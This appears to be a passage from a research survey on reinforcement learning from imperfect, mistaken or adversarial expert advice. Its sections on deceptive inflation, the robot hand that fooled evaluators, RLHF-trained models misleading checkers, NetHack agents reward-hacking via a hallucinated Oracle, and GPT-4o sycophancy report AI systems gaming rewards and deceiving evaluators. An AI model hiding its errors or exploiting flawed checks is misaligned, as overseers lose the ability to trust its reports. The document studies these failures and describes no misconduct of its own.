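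*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that in tasks with several steps, the same formula applies at each step, but with the action's long-run value in the exponent instead of its immediate reward. An action with zero probability under the expert's policy stays at zero whatever its reward, as it did when Plisnier and colleagues multiplied an agent's probabilities by an adviser's. Weakening the penalty does not change this. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that as β approaches zero, the agent plans as usual, but only among the actions to which the reference policy gives some probability.

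The penalty can also make a biased agent look successful. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses over its whole run compared with a chosen reference policy. For agents trained with the penalty, researchers often use the best policy under the penalised objective as the reference, but the penalty pulls that policy towards the expert too. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that an algorithm with very low regret on this measure may not do as well as possible when regret is measured without the penalty.

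### Dogmatic priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a prior can make an agent follow almost any policy indefinitely. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI gives some initial probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its future rewards.

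To make AIXI follow a chosen policy, Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the policy. If the agent disobeys, the reward is zero forever, a state they call hell. They give this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number, and leave ε/(1 + ε) for all other environments. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell.

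While the agent obeys, the threatening environment produces exactly the same observations as the normal ones, so the agent stays 99% sure that it is in the threatening one, however long it lives. Even if disobedience would earn the maximum reward of 1 in every normal environment, its expected value is at most 0.01. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obedience. An obedient policy that earns 1 point in only 2% of episodes would be enough to keep the agent from ever trying a disobedient policy that always succeeds.

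An agent with such a *dogmatic prior* disobeys only if its expected reward falls below ε. An agent that never receives a reward may disobey sooner than one that receives occasional rewards, because it gradually learns that it has nothing to lose. How soon depends on ε, which the designer of the prior can make as small as they like.

The result does not hold for an agent that cares only about its next reward, which is, in Leike and Hutter's words, "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Bayesian agents also learn the best policy in environments where they can always recover from a mistake, provided that they look further and further ahead over time. The agent's beliefs about its own policy also become accurate, so it learns exactly how much reward it gets by obeying, but not how much it would have received otherwise.

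Leike and Hutter built these priors to cause failure and call them unnatural. No real expert offers a prior over all computable environments, but the warning "never leave this route, or you will die" has the same structure in a game where death is permanent. Obeying the warning saves the agent if it is true, but as long as the agent obeys, it sees exactly the same things whether the warning is true or false.

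### Experiments with mistaken and adversarial experts

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a Bayesian agent wrongly trusts an expert. The agent knew it was in one of 500 possible worlds, each with 50 actions. Every action produced a random outcome from −50 to 50, which was also the reward. The agent saw the outcomes of the expert's actions but not the actions themselves.

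A trusting agent assumes that every outcome comes from the best action. It multiplies the probability of each world by the chance that the best action in that world would have produced the outcome. It then practises by *Thompson sampling*, picking a world at random according to its current beliefs and taking the best action for that world.

Good advice helped a great deal when each world had its own set of outcome probabilities. After 2,000 outcomes from a perfect expert, the agents had almost no regret from the start of practice. The researchers then replaced some of the expert's outcomes with misleading ones:

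- The *mistaken expert* sometimes took a random action other than the best one. When this happened most of the time, the advice did not reduce regret at all. With fewer mistakes, the true world was still the one that best fitted the outcomes, so regret still fell towards zero, but much more slowly.
- The *adversarial expert* sometimes sent outcomes that made the agent believe it was in a different world, chosen so that the best action there would be a bad one in reality. When these outcomes made up most of the data, the agent had more regret than before it received any advice. When they were a small minority, it still learned to act well.

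Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the agent becomes "confidently wrong" once the share of adversarial outcomes passes a threshold. Beyond that threshold, more data from the expert makes the agent more certain of the wrong model of the world. Random mistakes are less dangerous because, like random errors in ratings, they do not all push the agent in the same direction.

They also tested an agent that doubts the expert. It keeps beliefs about how often the expert takes each action, as well as about the world. At each step, it learns from either the expert's outcome or its own, whichever it expects to reveal more about the best action. In this test, the expert took the best action half of the time and a random one otherwise. The trusting agent had high regret throughout, while the doubting agent detected that the expert was unreliable and learned from its own outcomes instead.

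The doubting agent could check the expert because each of its own actions gave it an informative number. With a sparse reward, its outcomes would almost always be zero, so it would have little to compare with the expert's. In a different set of tests, which comes closer to this situation, all 500 worlds had the same outcome probabilities but assigned them to different actions. The expert's outcomes then gave no information about which action was best, just as you can't work out how somebody plays from knowing that they win 4% of their games.

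The tests also favoured the agent in other ways. Its list of 500 worlds always included the true one, the expert could not invent outcomes, and each decision was complete in one step. Jarne Ornia and colleagues leave multi-step tasks and experts who change over time to future work.

### Forced exploration

All of these failures depend on the agent testing too little, so designers can force it to test more. If it must follow plan B in 5% of episodes, it collects the 150 tests needed to reverse its preference in about 3,000 episodes, and the 1,140 needed for a reliable comparison in about 22,800. If the expert is right and plan B succeeds only 1% of the time, the agent loses between one and two successes over 150 tests, a small loss compared with a mistake that could last forever.

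Harrison and colleagues found something similar for pricing, where two small changes to the greedy policy each keep the seller from learning too little. At a price of 1.1, for example, the two demand models predict sales to 41% and 47% of customers, so each customer's decision gives some evidence about which model is true. With either change, the seller's expected loss compared with a seller who knows the true model stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

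Forced exploration is less practical if the better plan takes many unusual steps, because an agent that explores one step at a time will rarely complete them all in a row. The agent has to commit to a whole plan for an episode instead, and an open-ended environment has far too many plans to test.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, which explores without a fixed rate, as a remedy for AIXI's failures. Under Thompson sampling, the agent chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being best. If the expert's advice leaves the agent assigning a 1% probability to plan B being better, it first tries plan B after about 100 episodes on average. If the probability is one in a million, it takes about a million episodes. An overconfident expert therefore delays correction far more under Thompson sampling than under exploration at a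 fixed rate.

Testing does the most harm when a failed test causes lasting damage. If plan B had a 1% chance of destroying a robot each time, 150 tests would have a 78% chance of destroying at least one. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which explores enough to approach the best possible value on average in every computable environment. To do so, it must take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, because even the best policy there gets little reward and is easy to learn. Designers can instead let the agent hand dangerous decisions to an adviser, but then it depends on advice again.

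### Fading and simulation

Designers can also reduce the influence of advice over time. Policy invariant explicit shaping does this by lowering the advice's weight to zero, and designers could do it with a penalty by lowering β. But if the agent has never tried plan B by the time the advice is gone, it still has to learn how good plan B is from a sparse reward, with the same 2% and 4% success rates as before.

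Good advice fades too. In a slow environment, it may disappear before the agent has seen enough successes to replace it. In a dangerous environment, the agent may have avoided a fatal action only because the expert warned against it, so the agent has no experience of its own to stop it from trying that action once the warning fades.

Simulated tests are quick and harmless. At one second per episode, the 2,280 episodes needed to compare plans A and B take 38 minutes. If each episode were a week-long medical treatment and the agent could treat only one patient at a time, the same comparison would take 44 years. For a computer game, the simulator is the game itself, so its results are exact and the main limit on testing is computing time.

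Programmers of a medical simulator have to specify how patients respond to treatment. Where nobody has measured this, they have to ask experts. If the expert who believes that plan B succeeds 1% of the time also supplies that figure for the simulator, plan B will succeed in about 1% of simulated episodes whatever its true success rate, and even a million episodes won't reveal the error.

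## Several experts who disagree or see only part of the environment

When an agent can't afford to test an expert's advice, its designers can at least ask other experts. This only helps to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. Suppose each expert's rating of an action is typically off by σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The average of N ratings is then typically off by

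σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the experts' errors are unrelated, they average out like one expert's random errors. But if the errors are correlated, with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.3, ten experts reduce the error only to 6.1 and a hundred to 5.5, which is close to the limit.

Voting works similarly. If eleven experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. If all eleven repeat what they read in the same guide, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If most experts misunderstand a question, so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven independent experts is right 25% of the time.

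Averaging does not remove differences in values either. Suppose seven NetHack players rate picking up a suit of armour at 8 out of 10, and three who avoid armour by choice rate it at 0. The average is 5.6, and asking a thousand players in the same proportions would not change it. Designers who only want the agent to win would want a rating of 8.

### Measured disagreement among experts

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts from language-processing research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals generated from patents on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. They measured how often a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave exactly the same score as a particular expert. With no information about the expert, the model matched one of them 2.33% of the time and another 33.78%. After training on each expert's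 scores, it matched them between 22% and 46% of the time.

This is only indirect evidence that the experts disagree, because it shows how much each expert differs from one model rather than from the other experts. The study reports no direct measure of agreement between them.

Lin and colleagues edited the model to imitate each expert, first using a description of the expert's background and then adding the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 percentage points. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words. Some of the criteria may also be later rationalisations, because the experts wrote them down after scoring. Either way, an engineer who turns an expert's stated criteria into a reward function may be programming a rule that the expert does not follow.

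Experts also change their minds. When some of them rescored proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. The paper does not give the number of scores, but all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight.

The edited models matched the experts about a third of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% of the time on competitive advantage, need and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last three depend more on outside knowledge and values. Market size does not fit this explanation very well, since the models did relatively well on it even though the text of a proposal is a poor guide to it.

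### Following the best expert so far

If experts disagree and the agent can see how their advice turns out, it can gradually shift towards those who do well. In the classical version of this problem, N experts give advice on each of T occasions. Afterwards, the agent learns the loss that each expert's advice would have caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and after each outcome the agent multiplies the expert's weight by

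e^(−η × loss)

where η sets how strongly it reacts. On the next occasion, it picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The expected regret compared with the best single expert is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The proof, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), follows the sum of all the weights. The sum shrinks whenever the agent expects a loss, but it can never fall below the weight of the best expert. The agent therefore can't lose much more than the best expert does. A small η makes the agent slow to find good experts, and a large one makes it overreact to single outcomes. The best compromise, η = √(8 ln N / T), gives a regret of at most

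√((T/2) ln N)

With 10 experts, the bound averages 0.34 per outcome after 10 outcomes, 0.11 after 100 and 0.011 after 10,000. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. With 100 experts instead of 10, it rises from 0.11 to 0.15 after 100 outcomes. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, and nobody has to know in advance which experts are good.

However, the bound compares the agent only with the best expert in the group. If all ten experts recommend plan A, which succeeds 2% of the time, over plan B, which succeeds 4% of the time, an agent that follows them has no regret by this measure but misses half of the possible successes.

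The agent also has to learn what would have happened under every expert's advice, but in practice it usually sees only the result of the advice it followed. The standard regret bound for that case is √(2TN ln N), or an average of 0.68 per outcome for 10 experts after 100 outcomes. To guarantee an average regret below 0.02, the difference between the two plans, the designers need about 2,900 outcomes if the agent sees the results of all the advice, and about 115,000 if it sees only the results of the advice it followed. These are worst-case guarantees, so the agent may well learn sooner, but when rewards are sparse, 115,000 outcomes would clearly take a very long time to collect.

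The bound also does not carry over unchanged when actions alter later states. Suppose a corridor has a treasure at each end, and the agent starts in the middle, five steps from both. One expert always recommends left and the other always recommends right. An agent that follows either expert throughout reaches a treasure in five steps, but one that flips a coin at every step to choose between them needs 25 steps on average.

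In a longer task, following one expert can also make another's advice look bad. One NetHack player may recommend attacking a monster, assuming the hero has collected good armour, when the agent has skipped the armour on another player's advice. The agent can avoid this by following a single expert for a whole episode, but it then gets only one outcome per episode and learns nothing about how the other experts would have done.

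### Small errors that add up

Many experts only compare stretches of behaviour, so the agent never sees a loss for their advice. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse an agent that learns from M such experts over K episodes. In each episode, every expert says whether they prefer the agent's run to a run of a fixed reference policy. Each expert's probability of preferring the agent's run may differ from that of an ideal expert, who judges by the true objective, but these differences may add up to at most ω over all K episodes. For an expert who is always off by one percentage point, the total would reach 100 after 10,000 episodes.

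Shi and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, where K is the number of episodes and M is the number of sources. Regret here is the total shortfall in the probability that the ideal expert prefers the agent's run. Over 10,000 episodes, √(K/M) falls from 100 with one source to 10 with a hundred, but adding sources does not change ω.

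The proof for ω uses an example with two actions, each compared with a reference. Suppose the ideal expert prefers the better action to the reference 51% of the time and the worse action 50% of the time, while every source prefers either action to the reference 50% of the time. Over 10,000 episodes, each source's errors add up to at most 100. Even with a million sources, the answers give no information about which action is better. The agent can only guess, so on average it chooses the worse action in half of the episodes and loses 0.01 each time, or 50 in total.

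An agent can do much worse if it ignores the imperfection, pooling all the answers as if they were unbiased and exploring only enough to account for random noise. In some problems, its regret is at least on the order of ω√K, up to the maximum of K. With ω = 10 and 10,000 episodes, ω√K is 1,000, a hundred times ω. As the answers accumulate, the agent becomes confident in a biased estimate and rules out the true value. Shi and colleagues take the crucial step in their proof of this lower bound from earlier work on corrupted feedback.

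Their algorithm gives less weight to episodes in which its estimates are uncertain, because biased answers could do the most damage there. When the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions, regret grows roughly in proportion to √(K/M) + ω. When it doesn't, there is an additional term that more sources do not reduce, because having ten experts watch a game of NetHack gives the agent no more experience of the dungeon than having one.

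The designers also have to supply an upper limit for ω, and the guarantee fails if they set it too low. A subjective expert with a fixed taste makes the same kind of error in every episode, so ω usually grows in proportion to K. No algorithm can then guarantee that the average regret goes to zero. The theory also assumes a single ideal objective and treats every departure from it as an error. Shi and colleagues leave genuine differences in what people want to future work, and they report no experiments.

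### Learning whom to trust

Instead of limiting the damage from all experts at once, the designers can try to find out which ones are unreliable. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this by adding a trust value α for each expert to the logistic model of comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(R_A − R_B)))

When an expert's trust value α is 1, this is the ordinary logistic model. An expert with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 prefers the worse clip as often as an expert with α = 1 prefers the better one. The software learns the rewards and the trust values together, so it can learn from an expert who reliably prefers the worse clip by reversing that expert's answers.

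Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same, so the comparisons alone can't show whether three experts are right and one is consistently wrong, or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every expert, which lets the majority decide which way the rewards first move. Experts who agree with that direction gain trust, and their greater influence then reinforces it.

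This was tested on simulated comparisons with four experts, and each test was repeated 200 times. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction. The alternative method started with large random rewards.

| Experts | Starting from zero | Starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

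With ten experts, the method was correct about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and close to chance when there were equal numbers of each. When adversarial experts were the majority, the method treated their answers as correct and reversed those of the reliable experts. Hosseini and colleagues also trained agents on four simulated control tasks, always with a reliable majority, and report that their method produced strong policies where trusting all experts equally failed.

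These simulated experts all judged by the same reward and differed only in how reliably they followed or opposed it. A real NetHack player might be right about fights but wrong about strategy, and a single trust value averages over the two. If most players share the same mistaken belief about strategy, the method would probably assign lower trust values to the few who know better.

### When the majority is wrong

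Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when most of the evaluators have the same bias. In one test, an agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid where the true rewards were 20 for the goal, −50 for lava, and −0.1 for a "candy" square. The agent saw only the rewards that simulated evaluators reported, and 80% of them reported 10 for the candy, so the average report was about 8 and the median was 10. Agents trained on either the average or the median pursued the candy.

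The Dawid–Skene algorithm, a more sophisticated method from 1979, estimates how reliable each evaluator is from how much the evaluators agree with one another. In a separate test with ten possible actions and 80% biased evaluators, it lost reward at the same steady rate as a plain average. It worked well when 20% of the evaluators were biased, began to get worse at 40%, and failed at 60%.

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that if the action with the best reported reward is actually worse than another action by Δ, any agent that learns to maximise the reported reward eventually loses about Δ at every step. Learning more efficiently only makes the agent reach this loss sooner.

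Their remedy weights evaluators as the classical expert-advice method does, but the loss is the difference between an evaluator's report and an independent check. When the agent steps into the lava, the check gives the true reward of −50, while the biased evaluators report −1. With η = 0.5, one of the settings they tried, a single check multiplies a biased evaluator's weight by e^(−24.5), or about 2 in 100 billion. The agent then ignores these evaluators on every other subject, including candy. The method worked on the grid when 80% of the evaluators were biased, and in a simulated hopping task where the biased majority penalised forward movement.

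How well the method works depends on what the check covers. On the grid, checking the lava was enough because the same evaluators misreported both the lava and the candy. An expert who honestly reports the danger of lava but overrates candy would pass the check and keep full influence. This seems quite likely when experts are sincere, since people can recognize obvious dangers and still misjudge what is worth pursuing. The theoretical guarantee against adaptive adversaries depends on the stronger assumption that the check gives the true reward plus random noise.

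The agent could also check the experts' ratings against an objective reward, but it could seldom do so when that reward is sparse.

### Why one agent chose the lowest-reward teacher

An agent can also favour the wrong adviser because of how its designers score its behaviour. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) let an agent choose between five teachers on a 10 × 10 grid. Of its choices, 93.16% went to the teacher with the lowest reward for reaching the goal, and only 1.49% went to a teacher with twenty times that reward. Mesto and Cruz conclude that agents value consistency over high rewards.

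The teachers were agents that the researchers had trained to reach the same corner with different rewards. The student always chose the teacher with the largest running total of past reward, the only rule Mesto and Cruz tried in this experiment. They argue that early failures favour teachers with small step penalties, whose totals fall more slowly. A calculation from the teachers' rewards does not support this. The table shows each teacher's total reward for a shortest route of 18 steps from the opposite corner and for 100 steps that never reach the goal, excluding any penalty for running out of time.

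| Teacher | Goal reward | Step penalty | Shortest route | 100 steps without the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | 0.1 | 98.3 | −10 |
| Low penalty | 10 | 0.01 | 9.8 | −1 |
| Balanced | 10 | 0.1 | 8.3 | −10 |
| High penalty | 10 | 1 | −7.0 | −100 |
| Conservative | 5 | 0.05 | 4.2 | −5 |

The student preferred the conservative teacher, although the low-penalty teacher should be ahead after failures and the high-reward teacher should be ahead after successes. Small penalties alone therefore can't explain the result.

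The selection rule could produce this result by accident. If the student happens to follow the conservative teacher on its first successful route, that teacher's total rises to 4.2, while the total for any untried teacher stays at zero. Each further success increases the lead, so the student may never try the high-reward teacher. A greedy agent fails in the same way, but a running total also favors a teacher simply for being chosen often. If the student had tried every teacher successfully a few times and compared averages, it would have chosen the high-reward teacher.

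The conservative teacher was also probably no more cautious than the others. Its goal reward and step penalty are exactly half those of the balanced teacher, and halving every reward does not change which policy is best. Yet the student chose the balanced, low-penalty and high-penalty teachers a combined total of only 5.35% of the time.

The teachers also differed in where they started their training and how much they explored. If the paper lists these settings in the same order as the teachers, the conservative teacher explored the most and may have learned to give good advice in more parts of the grid. The 93% figure comes from one scoring rule in one set-up, so it is not good evidence that agents prefer caution. A fairer test would put all rewards on the same scale, train the teachers the same way, and compare the running total with an average.

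### Experts who judge only what they can see

In an open-ended environment, experts often see only part of what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models an expert who sees some of what happened in a run, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the run by the return it probably had. An agent trained on these judgements learns to produce runs that look good to the expert.

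Suppose an agent has to install a program, and the expert sees only the log. A working installation is worth 6 and a failed one 0. The installation works half the time, and when it fails, an error message appears in the log. The agent can also hide error messages, which lowers the value of the run by 1 because it makes later repairs harder. An expert who sees a clean log is 90% sure that the installation worked, and therefore values the run at 5.4.

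If the agent leaves the messages visible, its true return averages 3. The expert's judgements average 2.7, because half the runs have a clean log and the other half show an error. If the agent hides the messages, the true return drops to 2, but every log is clean and the expert rates every run at 5.4. The agent therefore learns to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. This requires no intention to deceive, because training favours whatever the expert rates highly.

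A suspicious expert creates the opposite problem. Suppose the installation now always works, but the expert thinks a short, clean log means success only 30% of the time, and so judges such a run to be worth 1.8. The agent can produce a detailed log that proves the installation worked, but the extra time and clutter reduce the true return from 6 to 4. The expert's judgement rises from 1.8 to 4, so the agent learns to produce the detailed log every time. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the agent gives up real performance to correct the expert's low opinion of its work.

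They prove that if an agent does as well as possible by the expert's judgement but not by the true objective, it must show at least one of these two problems in comparison with the best policy. The reason is fairly simple. For any policy,

average judgement − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate

The agent's policy looks at least as good as the best policy but has a lower true return, so the expert must overestimate the agent's policy more than the best policy, or underestimate it less.

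More experts do not help if they all read the same log. An expert who starts the program would catch errors that the log doesn't show, but the designers could lose this information when they combine the opinions. If two experts read the log and a third tests the program, the two log readers win a majority vote. A method that learns to trust experts who agree with each other might even trust the tester less for disagreeing. It would be better to show all three the test result before they judge, so that every opinion takes it into account.

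When designers infer the reward, they can also account for what each expert could see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes identifies the true return function, apart from a constant. In other cases, different return functions would lead to the same judgements, so no amount of feedback can distinguish between them. The method also requires designers to know what the experts believe about the parts of the environment they can't see.

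A well-known real example of deceptive inflation predates the theory. *Learning from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 post about experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

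Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later tested this with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes per answer to check a model's work before and after it was trained on human feedback. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming tasks. They were limited more by time than by what they could see of the model's work, so the experiment tests a closely related claim rather than the theory itself. An expert judging a NetHack game that lasts tens of thousands of turns would probably face both limits.

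## How advice and the objective reward combine unpredictably

Sensible advice can still lead to unintended behavior if it teaches an agent skills that help it exploit a flaw in the objective reward. A clear example is *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023), which used a language model to advise agents playing NetHack. The agents completed a task on which no earlier method had made progress without human demonstrations, but when the researchers watched them play, they found that the agents were not doing what the task was meant to require.

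### Turning game messages into advice

NetHack shows a short message on about 10–20% of its screens, such as "The door opens" or "You kill the newt!". Klissarov and colleagues collected these messages from agents that were learning to maximise the game's score. They showed Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 500,000 pairs of messages and asked which in each pair was the better sign of progress. The model could also decline to choose. The prompt described a good player as one who maximises the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

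A neural network learned a reward for each message from these choices, using the same logistic model that researchers use for human comparisons. The researchers then set the reward to zero for messages in the lower half of the ratings, because they thought small differences there were mostly noise. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game. A second appearance therefore earns an eighth of the original reward, and even endless repetition earns a total of only about 1.2 times the original. Without this division, agents went into endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their set of actions did not allow.

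For tasks with a sparse reward, the agent trained on the sum

total reward = 0.1 × advice + 10 × task reward

### What the advice did well

Agents trained on the advice alone achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to how the agents played. The score rewards going deeper straight away, so agents trained on it rushed down and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Agents trained on the advice killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which is closer to how people play.

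Agents trained on the score killed the hero's pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the advice, although the second figure varied a lot between training runs. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the agent points.

The adviser often rewarded steps toward a goal rather than the goal itself. Opening a door has no value in itself, but there is usually something new behind it, which is why the researchers compare the advice to a value function. Rewarding such steps helped in this case, probably in part because repeated messages soon stopped earning a reward.

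The success on the score is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the prompt mentioned the score and several ways of raising it. The adviser still did well without these hints, but not as well. A more serious limitation is that the messages came from agents that had trained on the score for up to a billion steps. As *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* points out, collecting varied data often requires a reward that an agent can already learn from, and the lack of such a reward is the reason for seeking advice.

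The advice also contained mistakes. The adviser's favourite messages included "It's a wall", and it had a general tendency to prefer longer messages.

### The hallucinated oracle

In the hardest task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for standing near the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents trained on the advice alone. Agents trained on the sum succeeded about 30% of the time, yet they almost never went past the first level. They had learned the following trick:

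1. The agent survives near the start for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate.
3. While the hero hallucinates, the game draws monsters as random creatures and characters. The agent lets a monster come close and does not attack it, even if the monster attacks first.
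4. If the hero survives and is still hallucinating, the game may draw the monster as the Oracle. The program that runs the task only checks whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the hero, so it records a success and pays the reward.

The advice encouraged the first half of this trick for good reasons. Reports of kills and questions about whether to eat a corpse were among the messages the adviser rated highest, and eating corpses is a normal way to avoid starving.

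The second half goes against the advice, because the agent has to give up the reward for killing the monster. But the task reward was far larger. One success added 10 × 50 = 500 to the total, while a message rated one standard deviation above average added 0.1 when it first appeared. An agent would need 5,000 such messages to match the reward for one sighting of the Oracle, real or not. Once an agent had found the trick by chance, the advice could do very little to discourage it.

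### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, which they define as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour on their own. The table gives a simplified example of how this can happen. The 15 is 30% of the Oracle reward of 50, and the other scores are invented. The sum is unweighted to keep the numbers small.

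| Policy | Task reward | Advice | Sum | When the agent learns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wander until killed | 0 | 1 | 1 | It starts with this policy |
| Fight, eat and explore near the surface | 0 | 10 | 10 | With the advice alone, or on the way to a higher sum |
| Fight and eat, then hallucinate the Oracle | 15 | 8 | 23 | With the sum |
| Go down and find the real Oracle | 40 | 9 | 49 | With the sum, if it does not find the trick first |

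When trained on the task reward alone, the agent earns nothing at first, whatever it tries, so it keeps wandering. When trained on the advice alone, it learns to fight, eat and explore, and it has no reason to change because both ways of seeing the Oracle score lower. When trained on the sum of the two, it learns the same skills first. Because it then regularly kills and eats monsters, it will sooner or later eat a yellow mold, and may then see an Oracle that isn't real. To reach the real one instead, it would have to give up a trick that works and make dangerous descents that earn less until it has mastered them.

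In this example, the best policy under the summed reward is the one the designers wanted, but the agent fails to learn it because the trick is easier to find. Even a bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged would not rule out this outcome, because a hallucinated Oracle triggers the task reward itself.

The task reward was flawed from the start, so the term "misalignment by composition" is slightly misleading in suggesting that two harmless rewards became harmful together. The task reward looked harmless by itself only because agents trained on it alone learned nothing. A more capable agent might have learned to exploit the flaw without any advice.

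A second experiment supports this reading. Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that the agent had to stand by the Oracle without hallucinating. Agents trained on the advice and the corrected task reward still solved the task, though less often. In the simplified example, the correction reduces the sum for the trick from 23 to 8. The agent earns more than that by playing normally, so it has no reason to settle for the trick and can go on to find the real Oracle.

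### The effect of rewording the prompt

The researchers also gave the adviser a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the adviser to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. With this prompt, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle instead of learning the trick.

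The new wording changed some of the model's preferences, which changed the rewards and then what the agents learned. Klissarov and colleagues do not identify which of the changed preferences mattered. Making descending slightly more attractive early in training may have been enough for agents to find the real Oracle before they found the trick.

This shows that two prompts most people would consider equivalent can lead to very different behaviour. The researchers compared only two wordings on this task, so we can't infer how often this happens. To find out, they would need to train several agents with each of many wordings and check whether the results differ more between wordings than between repeated runs with the same wording. On the score task, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts. The researchers suggest that wording matters less when many kinds of behaviour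 can succeed.

Some effects of the prompt were predictable. Compared with a prompt without hints, one favouring gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, and one favouring combat led to 150% more kills. A prompt that favoured going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. The combat prompt also raised the rating of a message that appears when the hero is about to attack the pet dog, a side effect its writers probably did not intend.

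How well someone can predict a result also depends on what they can examine. Nobody could have foreseen the trick from the adviser's prompt alone. Someone who had read the code of the Oracle check and knew about hallucination in NetHack might have seen that the trick was possible, but would probably not have guessed which prompt would lead to it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides a benchmark for predicting from training data whether a language model will develop faults such as flattering its users. In a similar test for NetHack, people could examine the prompt, the message rewards and the code of the check, then predict the agent's behaviour before training begins.

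### A later system with the same flaw in its test

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* describes ONI, a 2025 system in which a smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rates new messages while the agent is playing, so no messages need to be collected in advance. The language model is much slower than the game, so it rates at most about 0.04% of what the agent sees, but many messages recur, and a neural network can estimate ratings for the rest.

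The best version of ONI matched Motif on the score and on two tasks that involved reaching deeper levels. It did worse on the Oracle task, though far better than agents with only the task reward, which failed completely. The researchers knew that agents could cheat on this task and kept it "for completeness". They do not report how their agents completed it, so the success rate may count hallucinated Oracles as well as real ones. If so, ONI's lower rate could mean that its agents cheated less.

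The team also reran Motif with newer language models and found no significant difference between advisers with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the original experiments with Llama 2, agents with the largest adviser completed the Oracle task much more consistently than those with smaller ones. The new runs are the closest thing to a replication, but the team measured only how often agents completed the task. Nobody seems to have published an independent check of whether agents learn the trick again.

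Another comparison suggests that the adviser may not need much expertise for these tasks. A simple program rewarded messages for containing words similar to those in a description of the goal, and it did as well as the language models or nearly so. But its agents behaved almost identically whether the goal was to collect gold without killing monsters or to kill monsters without collecting gold, whereas ONI's agents pursued whichever goal they were given.

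### Combined rewards in language models

Developers of language models also combine several rewards, sometimes with similarly unexpected results. In April 2025, for example, an update to the model GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

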